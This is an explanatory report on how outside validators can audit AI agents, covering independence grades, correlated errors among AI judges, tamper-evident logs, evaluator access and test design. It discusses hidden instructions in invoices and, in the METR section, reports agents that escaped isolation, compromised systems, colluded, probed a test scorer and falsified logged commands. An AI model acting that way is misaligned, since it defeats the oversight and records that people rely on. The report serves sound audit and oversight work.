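A validator with no financial ties can still fail to give a second opinion if it uses the same AI model as the agent it is checking. The purchasing agent handles about 50,000 invoices a year, so a validator that wants to examine all of them will probably use an AI tool to read them. If that tool shares the agent's model, an invoice worded to deceive the agent may also deceive the tool, and the validator would then report in good faith that nothing was wrong. This could easily happen by accident, because most agents run on one of three model families and a validator that picked a family at random would match the agent about a third of the time.

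*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes that every audit of an agent report three grades for independence, each from 0 to 3: principal (who controls the auditor), substrate (which components the auditor and the agent share) and evidence (who could have altered the records).

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI tools share with the agent | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
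|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model and version, instructions, filters, tools and hosting | The agent |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, filters or hosting, but a different version of the model | The company that runs the agent, or its provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company hires and pays | At most a cloud service | A provider that fabricates a record before anyone commits it to the log |
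| 3 | A regulator, insurer or other outside party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No learned component, and the auditor gets its data by a separate route | Someone who has broken the secure hardware that produces the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. If a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor uses the agent's own model to read the agent's account of its work, the scores are 3, 0 and 0, so the overall grade is 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that someone who wants an undeserved good report needs to defeat only one of the three. This reasoning depends on a 2 for control being worth about as much as a 2 for evidence, which they acknowledge is not guaranteed. They therefore want auditors to publish all three scores along with the overall grade.

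If a developer won't disclose which model or filters it uses, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1. This rule is sensible because a validator can't avoid a model it doesn't know about. A person who repeats a check by hand shares none of the agent's components, so that check is graded 3, as is a check by ordinary software with fixed rules. For a purchasing agent, such software can do much of the checking. It can compare the purchase order, the invoice and the delivery record, and a hidden instruction in the invoice won't make it ignore a mismatch.

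The grades do not account for a validator's stake in the outcome or for what a record covers. The control grade depends on who hires and pays the validator, so Kaufman Rossin would get a 2 if Bretton paid for the validation, whatever Kaufman Rossin's stake in Bretton's success. The evidence grade depends on who could alter a record, so a tamper-proof log that stops after the first 100 invoices could still earn a 3. To make coverage clear, Ghanem and Al-Bander ask auditors to state separately which events each record covers and what it excludes.

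### How much a second opinion is worth

The grade for shared components has some mathematics behind it. Suppose the agent and the validator's tool each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 10 faults in 1,000. If they always miss the same ones, both will miss 100, and the second check is worthless. Between these extremes, with *p* as the chance of a miss and ρ (rho) as the correlation between the two sets of misses,

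chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

At a correlation of 0.44, this gives 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 0.05. Both would miss the same 50 or so faults in 1,000, five times as many as if their misses were unrelated.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one would expect. The average of *n* independent opinions becomes steadier as *n* grows, because individual errors cancel out. Correlated errors cancel less. Statisticians express this by asking how many independent opinions would give an equally steady average:

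n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine AI judges with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to about two independent judges, since 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the equivalent number above 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven model families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, using 100 human answers to each question as the reference. The average correlation between the models' errors on the main set of 1,000 questions was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. Ghanem and Al-Bander's figure of 0.44 for this correlation is only approximate, because they calculated it from "roughly two" votes.

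All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, so unanimity was much weaker evidence than it looked. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions and the best single judge on 71.8%. On a second set of questions, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

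These results may not carry over to audits, since the judges answered language questions rather than looking for wrongful payments. People also disagree on some of the questions, so a few of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on a different task, in which the judges chose the better of two answers. At the least, a validator shouldn't present agreement between several AI tools as several independent confirmations, even if the tools come from different companies.

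The benefit of adding a third or a ninth tool is less clear. Ghanem and Al-Bander first assumed that all reviewers with the same components miss certain faults. On that assumption, if each reviewer misses 10% of faults and their misses have a correlation of about 0.44, nine reviewers would all miss 4.64% of faults, barely less than two reviewers would. Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, pointed out that the same correlation could arise because some faults are harder to spot than others. Under this explanation, nine reviewers would all miss only 0.94%. Data on pairs of reviewers fit both explanations equally well, so researchers would need to test panels of three or more to tell them apart.

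### An external firm or an internal team?

Ghanem and Al-Bander use their model to compare ways of auditing an agent that checks purchases. An external firm that uses the agent's own model family detects 8.9% of faults in the worst case, while an internal team with different tools and better-protected records detects 51.6%. This seems to contradict the lesson from Gujarat.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated both percentages from numbers they chose and did not measure any audits. The model calculates how likely it is that the auditor's AI finds a fault the agent has missed and that somebody then reports it.

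| | External firm | Internal team |
|---|---|---|
| Grades for control, components and evidence | 2, 0, 2 | 1, 3, 3 |
| Assumed share of misses with a common cause | 90% | 5% |
| Resulting chance that the auditor's AI finds the fault | 9.9% | 85.9% |
| Assumed chance that somebody reports it | 90% | 60% |
| Worst-case detection | 8.9% | 51.6% |

If the agent misses 100 faults, the external firm's AI misses 90 of them for the same reasons. It finds almost all of the other 10, and the firm reports 90% of what its AI finds, or about 9 faults. The internal team's AI misses only 5 for the same reasons as the agent and finds about 86, but the team reports only 60% of those, or about 52. "Worst case" refers to the hardest of four kinds of fault: a hidden instruction that suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice with a changed payee, an operator rewriting the log, and secret coordination between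 the agent and the auditor's AI.

The paper's own checks show that its estimates vary widely with its assumptions. The internal team's 5% assumes that it uses models from several vendors as well as fixed-rule software. The software doesn't help against hidden instructions, and if the other models share as many blind spots with the agent as Kohli's judges seemed to share with one another, the team's figure drops from 51.6% to 30.6%. For an internal team that uses the agent's own model family and ordinary logs, the paper's model gives 5.9% on the two kinds of fault that such logs can reveal. That figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% as the share of common misses varies between 80% and 95% and the chance of reporting between 40% and 80%. Varying the share of common misses over the same range would put the external firm's figure between about 4.5% and 17.6%.

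Ghanem and Al-Bander also varied the basic rate of misses from 2% to 30%. The ranking of their eight set-ups held as long as they kept the differences they had assumed between the four grades for shared components, but it no longer held when they halved those differences. They advise against quoting any of the percentages as the detection rate to expect from a real system.

Some of the simplifications favour one side. The model assumes the auditors cannot find faults themselves, so an external firm with skilled human testers could do much better than 8.9%. It also has no penalty for false alarms, so an AI tool that flagged every invoice would get a perfect score for finding faults.

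The Gujarat results cast doubt on another assumption, that an external firm reports 90% of what it finds even when the company under audit is paying. Auditors paid this way in Gujarat reported about a third of the violations. Pollution auditors who often skip the measurements are an imperfect guide to AI validators, but if the external firm also reported only a third of what it found, its 8.9% would become about 3%. In the paper's version where the external firm uses different components and attested records, the worst case would fall from 77.3% to below 30%. An internal team has at least as much reason to keep quiet, so its 60% may also be too high.

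The model therefore supports the advice to use different tools from the agent's, because doing so helps regardless of who does the audit. It gives much weaker support to the priorities that Ghanem and Al-Bander draw from it: protected records first, different components second, and a change in who controls the auditor last. That order depends heavily on how honestly people report under pressure, which is only an assumption in the model but was measured in the Gujarat experiment.

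Even without better data, the purchasing agent's validator can ask the vendor which model the agent uses, choose a different model for its own tools, and write the payment checks as fixed rules. This should cost far less than changing how a whole industry pays its auditors.

### Finding enough qualified validators

The number of qualified validators depends on what counts as a qualification, which the field hasn't settled. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, a grasp of the law and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how to apply these skills and how much of each a person needs. Testing an AI agent that makes purchases would also require someone who understands payment fraud. Even a good accounting firm or machine-learning laboratory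 might have only some of the skills needed.

The shortage of validators depends partly on how much of their work they have to repeat. If an engagement takes one team six weeks, the team can finish about eight a year, so four teams could validate each of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index once a year. But if every agent got a new model every two months and each change required a full validation, the work would need roughly 23 teams. Pre-agreed change plans and automatic monitoring would reduce this number a good deal.

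Proposals for training mostly involve specialisation. Groves and colleagues recommend certifying people in modular tracks, so that someone who works on financial systems can show different skills from someone who works on social media. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities. Where no single organisation has all the expertise, they would let auditors subcontract or form consortia. This could suit purchasing agents, with an accounting firm responsible for the payment controls and a security laboratory for the forged invoices. The British government has published a plan to make third-party AI assurance a profession.

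The people Groves and colleagues interviewed supported certification but doubted that it would solve everything, and they disagreed about who should grant it. Some also worried that the work would narrow to what the standards cover. Certification can help a buyer avoid an incompetent validator, but it does not prevent the kind of leniency seen in Gujarat.

The AAL cost estimates above are only a loose guide to what an agent's vendor would pay. A narrow check of payment limits on one customer's agent should cost much less, while a test of a general-purpose agent with dozens of tools could cost more than the vendor earns from it. A simple way to judge a quotation, based on the Gujarat example, is to compare it with the cost of the work. If the fee would pay one tester for three days but the report describes a month of testing by a team, the validator probably didn't do all of it.

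### Insurance as a source of demand

Validators will train more staff only if someone keeps paying for validations, and insurers might ensure that. An insurer can't set a sensible price for a risk it can't measure, so it has a reason to ask for evidence before covering losses from an agent. The adviser in the Observer points to cyber insurance, where insurers made multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity when logging in) a condition of cover, and companies that wanted to stay insured adopted it. Insurers have begun to do something similar for agents by writing cover based on AIUC-1, a standard that relies on independent audits.

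Validating an agent is harder than the encouraging comparison with cyber insurance suggests. Multi-factor authentication is either on or off, and an insurer can check it with a few questions. An agent may pay some forged invoices and reject others, and its behaviour can change with the next model. An insurer might settle for checking a few simple controls, such as a daily payment cap, which would be useful but much narrower than validating the agent.

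Whether an insurer will pay for validation also depends on how much it would save compared with the fee. Suppose a policy covers a loss of $1 million, and a good validation would cut the chance of that loss from 5% a year to 2%. The insurer would save an average of $30,000 a year on that customer, far less than a $300,000 fee. Across 200 customers with the same agent, it would save $6 million a year. Insurers therefore have a strong reason to want the common product validated, but little reason to pay for examining each customer's settings.

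An insurer could also worry about the same 200 customers, because one bad model update could cause wrongful payments at all of them in the same week, whereas fires and burglaries mostly happen one at a time. The insurer can respond by demanding better validation, but it can also exclude AI from its policies, and then it has no reason to demand validation. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests about such exclusions, and to require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from frontier companies. Two contributors to their paper work for the AI Underwriting Company, which would presumably gain from a larger insurance market.

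Large buyers may provide steadier demand for validation. PACT AI, which started in the summer of 2026, brings companies that use AI together with insurers, technical experts and civil society groups to promote independent verification. Its members include the National Retail Federation, a US trade body, and the hospital operators Mount Sinai and Denver Health. The adviser in the Observer says that the group is at an early stage and that its value will depend on whether members adopt common requirements. A group like this could also choose the validators, which a single small customer of a purchasing agent could not do.

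## Getting access and records that can be trusted

Even an honest validator that buyers choose and pay properly can check only what the vendor and the model's developer let it see. A validator of the purchasing agent would want seven kinds of access. If any one were missing, it would have to take the vendor's word for part of a claim.

| Access | What the validator does with it | What it cannot check otherwise |
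|---|---|---|
| Queries to a working copy of the agent | Sends in genuine and forged invoices and counts the wrong payments | The claimed rate of wrong payments |
| Action logs from the live agent | Matches the entries with the bank statement | Whether the agent's record is complete |
| Reasoning traces (text that a model generates before it acts) | Looks for payments that were right only by luck | Whether a low error rate on test invoices is likely to last |
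| A version with safeguards off | Sends forgeries straight to the model | How much the low error rate on forgeries depends on the email filter |
| Configuration (instructions, tools, permissions) | Reads the payment rules and tries to get around them | Whether anything enforces the permissions, and whether the tested agent matches the live one |
| Staff interviews | Asks the employee who approves large payments what she looks at | Whether her approval is a real check or just a click |
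| Incident files | Reads about past wrong payments and what the vendor did about them | Whether customers have already found faults that the tests missed |

The need for a version with safeguards off is the least obvious. Suppose the email filter stops 99% of forged invoices and the model pays 20% of those that reach it. Out of 1,000 forgeries, 10 get through and 2 are paid, so a tester with ordinary access measures an error rate of 0.2%. But once a fraudster finds wording that the filter misses, the agent will pay 20% of the forgeries that use it. The tester could hardly discover this without that version, because a model that paid 40% would make only 4 wrong payments in the same test, and the difference between 2 and 4 could easily be due to chance.

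Reasoning traces are the least dependable item in the table, since a model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with its action. They can still reveal a problem when the payment itself was correct. For example, a trace might show that the model matched the supplier's name but ignored the account number.

The vendor cannot grant all of this access. It controls the configuration and the incident files, but the customer has the bank statement and employs the person who approves payments. Only the model's developer can switch off safeguards built into the model. A validator that signs a contract only with the vendor may find out halfway through the work that it has no agreement covering what the customer and the developer control.

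### Why queries alone are not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that rigorous audits require more than access to a model's inputs and outputs. With that access alone, a tester has to happen upon an input that triggers a fault. With the model's weights, the tester can search for such inputs systematically, examine the model's internals, or retrain the model slightly to see whether a suppressed ability returns. Documents about how the developer built and tested the model can help explain where a fault came from.

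The conclusion also holds for the purchasing agent, although the weights matter less. The validator has to see the rule that sets the $5,000 limit, because test invoices alone are not enough to establish that the bank connection enforces it.

Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and products that anyone can use. When developers grant more access, they usually negotiate a separate contract each time, and the public rarely sees the terms.

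Developers have several reasons to limit what they share. The Frontier Model Forum points out that repeating a developer's tests can take a lot of time and computing power, and may require a nearly identical version of the model along with the exact prompts and scoring rules. A detailed description of a safeguard can also help someone defeat it. Developers have trade secrets to protect as well. The Forum says that some tests depend on company techniques or infrastructure that a developer cannot safely share, and Anthropic lists computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material.

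These are good reasons not to publish everything, but weaker reasons to deny a validator access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the validator's team could view the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. For material too sensitive even for that, they suggest AI-generated summaries or analyses, though the validator then has to trust the model that wrote them.

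Developers already use milder versions of this arrangement. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It tried to mark each place where a conclusion depended on evidence the public could not see, which takes almost no effort and lets readers see which conclusions they have to take on trust. Anthropic has since made outside review part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of its models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, a third party must review a risk report if the model is "highly capable" and the report is "significantly redacted". GovAI calls the capability condition a very high bar, and Anthropic itself decides whether the redactions are significant.

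The vendor of a purchasing agent has less to protect. Its payment rules are hardly a trade secret, and a read-only account would let the validator see them but not change anything. Customers' invoices are more sensitive because they reveal prices and bank details, but the validator can read them at the customers' offices.

### Making a log tamper-evident

Access to records is of limited use if someone could have changed them first. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that even white-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit when nobody can vouch for the material. If the purchasing agent's log is an ordinary file on the vendor's server, anyone with an administrator's password can delete the line that records a $4,900 payment. Four methods can make such changes detectable, and they work best when each builds on the one before.

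The payment software signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later changes an entry from $4,900 to $490, the check fails. The secret key has to be kept where the agent can't reach it, or the agent could sign false entries. Signatures don't reveal a deleted entry, because the remaining entries still pass the check.

**Hash chaining.** A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string, and nobody has a practical way to find two different inputs that give the same string. The software calculates a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

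hash(n) = H(entry n, hash(n − 1)).

If someone deletes entry 57 from a hash-chained log, the hash of entry 58 no longer matches what comes before it. Inserting or reordering entries also breaks the chain. But a vendor that holds the signing key can delete entry 57, recalculate every later hash and sign everything again, and the new chain will look valid. The vendor can also remove the most recent entries without breaking the chain.

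Every hour, the vendor sends the latest hash to an outside witness, which stores it with the time. The witness sees only a short string and learns nothing about the invoices. If the vendor later rewrites entry 57, or removes any entry the witness has already covered, the altered chain will no longer produce the hash that the witness holds.

Ghanem and Al-Bander model their approach on certificate transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. It uses a Merkle tree, in which software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash remains. The witness stores this final hash. A validator can then confirm that an entry belongs to the log without reading all the others. In a log of 50,000 invoices, this takes at most 16 other hashes, because 16 rounds of pairing can cover up to 65,536 (2^16) entries.

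A witness cannot expose changes made before it receives the hash. If the agent handles 25 invoices an hour and the vendor sends a hash every hour, the vendor can alter up to 25 entries before sending each one. It can also write a false entry in the first place.

**Attested hardware.** Some processors have a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The processor can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies which program is running there. If the logging program runs in the protected area, the validator can confirm that the agreed program produced a log entry, so the vendor cannot forge one by hand. The validator still has to trust the processor's maker. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme assumes that nobody has compromised the hardware or the witness.

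None of these methods shows whether the information was true when it reached the logging program. If another program reports a payment of $490 when the bank sent $4,900, the log will preserve the wrong figure. The log will also miss a payment that someone makes directly with the agent's bank password, because it never passes through the logging program.

Genuine records can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a provider of verification services that examined its own records of 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page, and in 74 of those cases it had stopped at exactly its maximum of about 8 megabytes. The hash of each shortened page was correct, but it covered only the beginning of the page. Signing the hash, having it witnessed and producing it in attested hardware would not have made it evidence about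 the rest.

The same could happen to a purchasing agent if its logging program stored only the first few pages of a long invoice and the changed bank details were on the last page. Ghanem and Al-Bander's rule is that if nobody has stated what a record covers, it cannot support any conclusion beyond what it contains. A validator can enforce this by asking for the size limit on stored files and counting the files that are exactly that size.

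Signatures, chaining and a witness need only ordinary software, so a vendor could add them to its payment log at modest cost. Attested hardware is harder to arrange, particularly if the model runs on its developer's servers. For payments, comparing the log with the customer's bank statement may provide much of the same protection.

### What METR could see at OpenAI

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited outsiders to examine how the agents had behaved. Their account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually specific about their access.

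Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total between 29 July and 16 August.

| Kind of access | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Queries | None to the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, but ample use of GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model behind the rest |
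| Action logs | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up, but no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Reasoning traces | Raw text in all the transcripts, with permission to publish 30 excerpts |
| Versions with safeguards off | GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity filters, for analysing the data |
| Configuration | The agents' task instructions, but not an investigation of how their training had shaped them |
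| Staff interviews | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Incident files | No sight of OpenAI's own report before publication |

This was enough to establish that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

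METR would have seen less than a quarter of the transcripts if it had kept to the original two days and not returned. For the first two visits, it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can easily miss agents that used the message board but left few of those signs. After METR noted in a draft that its data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

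METR also tested how complete the new set was. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this sample, it estimated that the agents in its set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had gaps, it estimated that the set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A validator could check the purchasing agent's log in the same way, by picking 100 payments at random from the bank statement and tracing each one back to the log.

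It was harder to establish that the records were true. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents made the log show a different command from the one that ran. METR found only small, obvious trials of this technique but could not rule out subtler ones. Signatures and hash chains would not have helped, because the entries were false before anyone could sign them.

By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board's contents, agents had obtained administrator rights over the system that held the board. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed. It thinks alterations were unlikely, but it could not check the agents' activity on the 19th. If an outside witness had stored regular hashes of the board from the beginning, METR could have checked directly for later changes. METR also had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, although it saw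 no sign of redaction.

METR needed AI to read the material, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). It estimates that the AI used about $400,000 in computing credits, more than the low end of the estimate for a whole AAL-1 engagement. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. One of its analyses left out a lot of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR noticed no deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have detected any.

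This is a real example of the problem of shared components described in the previous section. Someone else could fairly easily check the number of messages on the board, but an account of why the agents acted depends more on what GPT-5.6 Sol selected and how it summarised it. METR defends its use of AI by saying that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the same time without it.

The investigation's scope was also narrow. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and METR agreed to answer seven questions. These did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. Nearly all the data METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The investigation is therefore good evidence of what happened in about one week, but a company deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next agent would need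 answers to the questions it left out.

METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from the free computing credits. But it acknowledges that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions. METR depends on developers for future invitations, much as an auditor in Gujarat depended on the plant for future fees.

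### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators who already work inside a company don't have to wait for an invitation after something goes wrong. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explained that they would have access comparable to an employee's, watch models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff. This would let them investigate several of the questions that METR could not investigate at OpenAI. Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

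The first team started in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on the 15th that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, adds that the team has six members, who have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

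Anthropic keeps details of its architecture secret because validators are scarce and the same evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, if an assessment really needs them. METR's embedded team also has to keep its work secret from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

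For agents, the exclusion of customer data may matter more. If a purchasing agent built on Claude pays the wrong supplier, the evidence is in the customer's invoices and bank records. An evaluator embedded at Anthropic could learn a great deal about the model's training without ever seeing that payment. Embedded evaluation of the developer therefore cannot replace validation of the agent where a customer uses it.

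METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information.

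Among other conditions, Anthropic requires evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets these conditions fairly well. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, it receives no funding from AI companies and is funded by donations and public money. Accenture's independence is less clear. Its AI business, Faculty, will lead the partnership, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. This doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic pays Accenture, but a firm that expects to invest $1 billion in a partnership has a reason to keep it going.

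Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that Anthropic chooses its own evaluators and can presumably end the arrangement.

OpenAI has done less in public. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch story, reports that OpenAI promised a similar approach. Tom's Hardware noted in mid-October that OpenAI had not yet presented a plan.

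METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives a first indication of what deeper access can produce. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it harder for an outsider to rely on the conclusions alone. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, whereas the terms it announced for embedded evaluators on 15 October limited redactions to narrow categories.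 The assessment may therefore not have been done under those terms.

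## Testing what the agent does

Once a validator has a working copy of the purchasing agent and records it can trust, it has to decide which invoices to test, how many to use, and what counts as a failure. These choices can determine the result. For example, an agent that never paid anybody would pass a test that counted only wrong payments.

### A test plan for the purchasing agent

A useful plan covers ordinary work and the situations most likely to cause trouble. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft whose first author is a former acting head of the OCC, list many such situations. They include tasks at the edge of what the agent may do, tools that fail, records that contradict each other, instructions hidden in outside material, and handovers to a person who is slow to respond. They would also have testers record which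 situations they covered and flag the gaps. For the purchasing agent, the plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the tester feeds in | What counts as a failure | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | A random sample of last year's invoices | A wrong payment, or a genuine invoice left unpaid | An error rate for invoices like last year's |
| Rare cases | Credit notes, foreign currencies, duplicates, a bank connection that fails during a payment | The same, or no request for help when records conflict | A separate error rate for each kind of case |
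| Hostile instructions | Invoices and emails with planted instructions | Any payment to a false account, or any change to supplier details | How hard these testers found it to deceive the agent |
| Attempts to exceed permissions | Amounts just above and below $5,000, split invoices, emails that claim a manager's authority | Any unapproved payment above the limit | That the limits withstood these attempts |

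Rare cases need separate samples. If credit notes make up 1% of invoices, a random sample of 3,000 invoices will contain only about 30. An agent that mishandles one credit note in 20 would still have a 21% chance of getting all 30 right.

Some rare cases start in the software around the agent. Suppose the bank connection fails after sending the money but before confirming the payment. An agent that tries again will pay the supplier twice. Testers can cause such failures on purpose. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and most of the 15 models they tested coped well. Many of the models had more trouble when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. A tester should therefore give the purchasing agent the same job in several wordings.

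The employee who approves payments above $5,000 should also be tested, since she is one of the controls. If she approves everything by reflex, the agent is in effect working alone. Hsu and colleagues would measure how long she takes to approve payments and how often she changes or rejects one. They would also occasionally send her incorrect payments, which the software would block even if she approved them. If she catches 24 of 30 planted errors, the validator can say with 95% confidence that she catches between 61% and 92% of errors like these. Planting more errors would narrow that range, but it might also make her more alert than usual.

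### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agent handles every one of *n* test invoices correctly. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The validator can reject any failure rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95% confidence, 300 clean runs support a failure rate below 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. The claim that no more than 1 invoice in 1,000 leads to a wrong payment therefore needs about 3,000 clean test invoices, as many as the customer receives in 15 working days.

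Each failure raises the number of invoices needed:

| Wrong payments found | Invoices needed to support "below 1%" | Invoices needed to support "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

A good agent can easily fail a test that allows no mistakes. Suppose the agent makes 1 wrong payment in 2,000, half the error rate the vendor claims. In a test of 3,000 invoices, it would make 1.5 wrong payments on average and have only a 22% chance of making none. A test of 20,000 invoices could allow up to 12 wrong payments and still support the vendor's claim, and the same agent would pass about 79% of the time. A vendor that trusts its agent should prefer the larger test, provided the validator can check that many results cheaply.

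The validator also has to set the test rules in advance. An agent with a 1-in-1,000 chance of making a wrong payment on each invoice has a 5% chance of processing 3,000 invoices without an error. If the vendor can repeat the test ten times with fresh invoices and publish the best result, the chance of reporting an error-free test rises to 40%. Hsu and colleagues want the minimum acceptable results set before the runs begin. The validator should also report every attempt.

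All of these figures assume that the runs are independent. Suppose the 3,000 invoices come from 30 suppliers, 100 from each, and each supplier always uses the same layout. An agent that misreads a layout once will probably misread it every time. If every invoice from a supplier gives the same result, the validator has only 30 independent observations, which support a failure rate below 10%, not 0.1%. Even if results for invoices from the same supplier have a correlation of only 0.1, the formula given earlier for AI judges shows that the 3,000 invoices are equivalent to about 3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 275 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 1.1%. Testers can reduce the problem by using more suppliers and clearing the agent's memory between runs.

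The rule of three also assumes that the test invoices are a fair sample of those the agent will receive, but fraudsters will keep looking for forgeries that get past the agent. If one forgery in 1,000 works, somebody who tries 1,000 different forgeries has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does. A clean result on 3,000 known forgeries is therefore evidence only about those forgeries. A more informative report would give the testers' experience, the time they spent, whether they could adjust their forgeries after each attempt, and the largest sum they extracted.

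Testing can continue after the agent goes live. The adviser in the Observer suggests expanding an agent's permissions only for tasks that someone has independently tested, and in proportion to what a failure could cost. The customer could start with a limit of $500, check the first 3,000 live payments, and then raise the limit. Small payments aren't a perfect guide to large ones, which may go to different suppliers under more complicated contracts, but a mistake at this stage would cost little.

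### Whether the agent can do it again

Running each test invoice once doesn't show whether the agent would handle it correctly the next time. If an agent succeeds on 95% of runs and its failures are independent, the probability that it succeeds eight times in a row is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of methods for measuring reliability, includes a strict repeated-run test called all-of-k, which an agent passes only if all *k* runs succeed, leave the correct records and cause no damage elsewhere.

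The 66% figure is also unreliable when runs are related. Depending on how its failures cluster, an agent with a 95% success rate could complete eight runs in a row anywhere between 60% and 95% of the time. It would complete all eight 95% of the time if its failures always came together, but then every payment could go wrong on a bad day. A faulty model update or a fraudster with a forgery that works could cause this.

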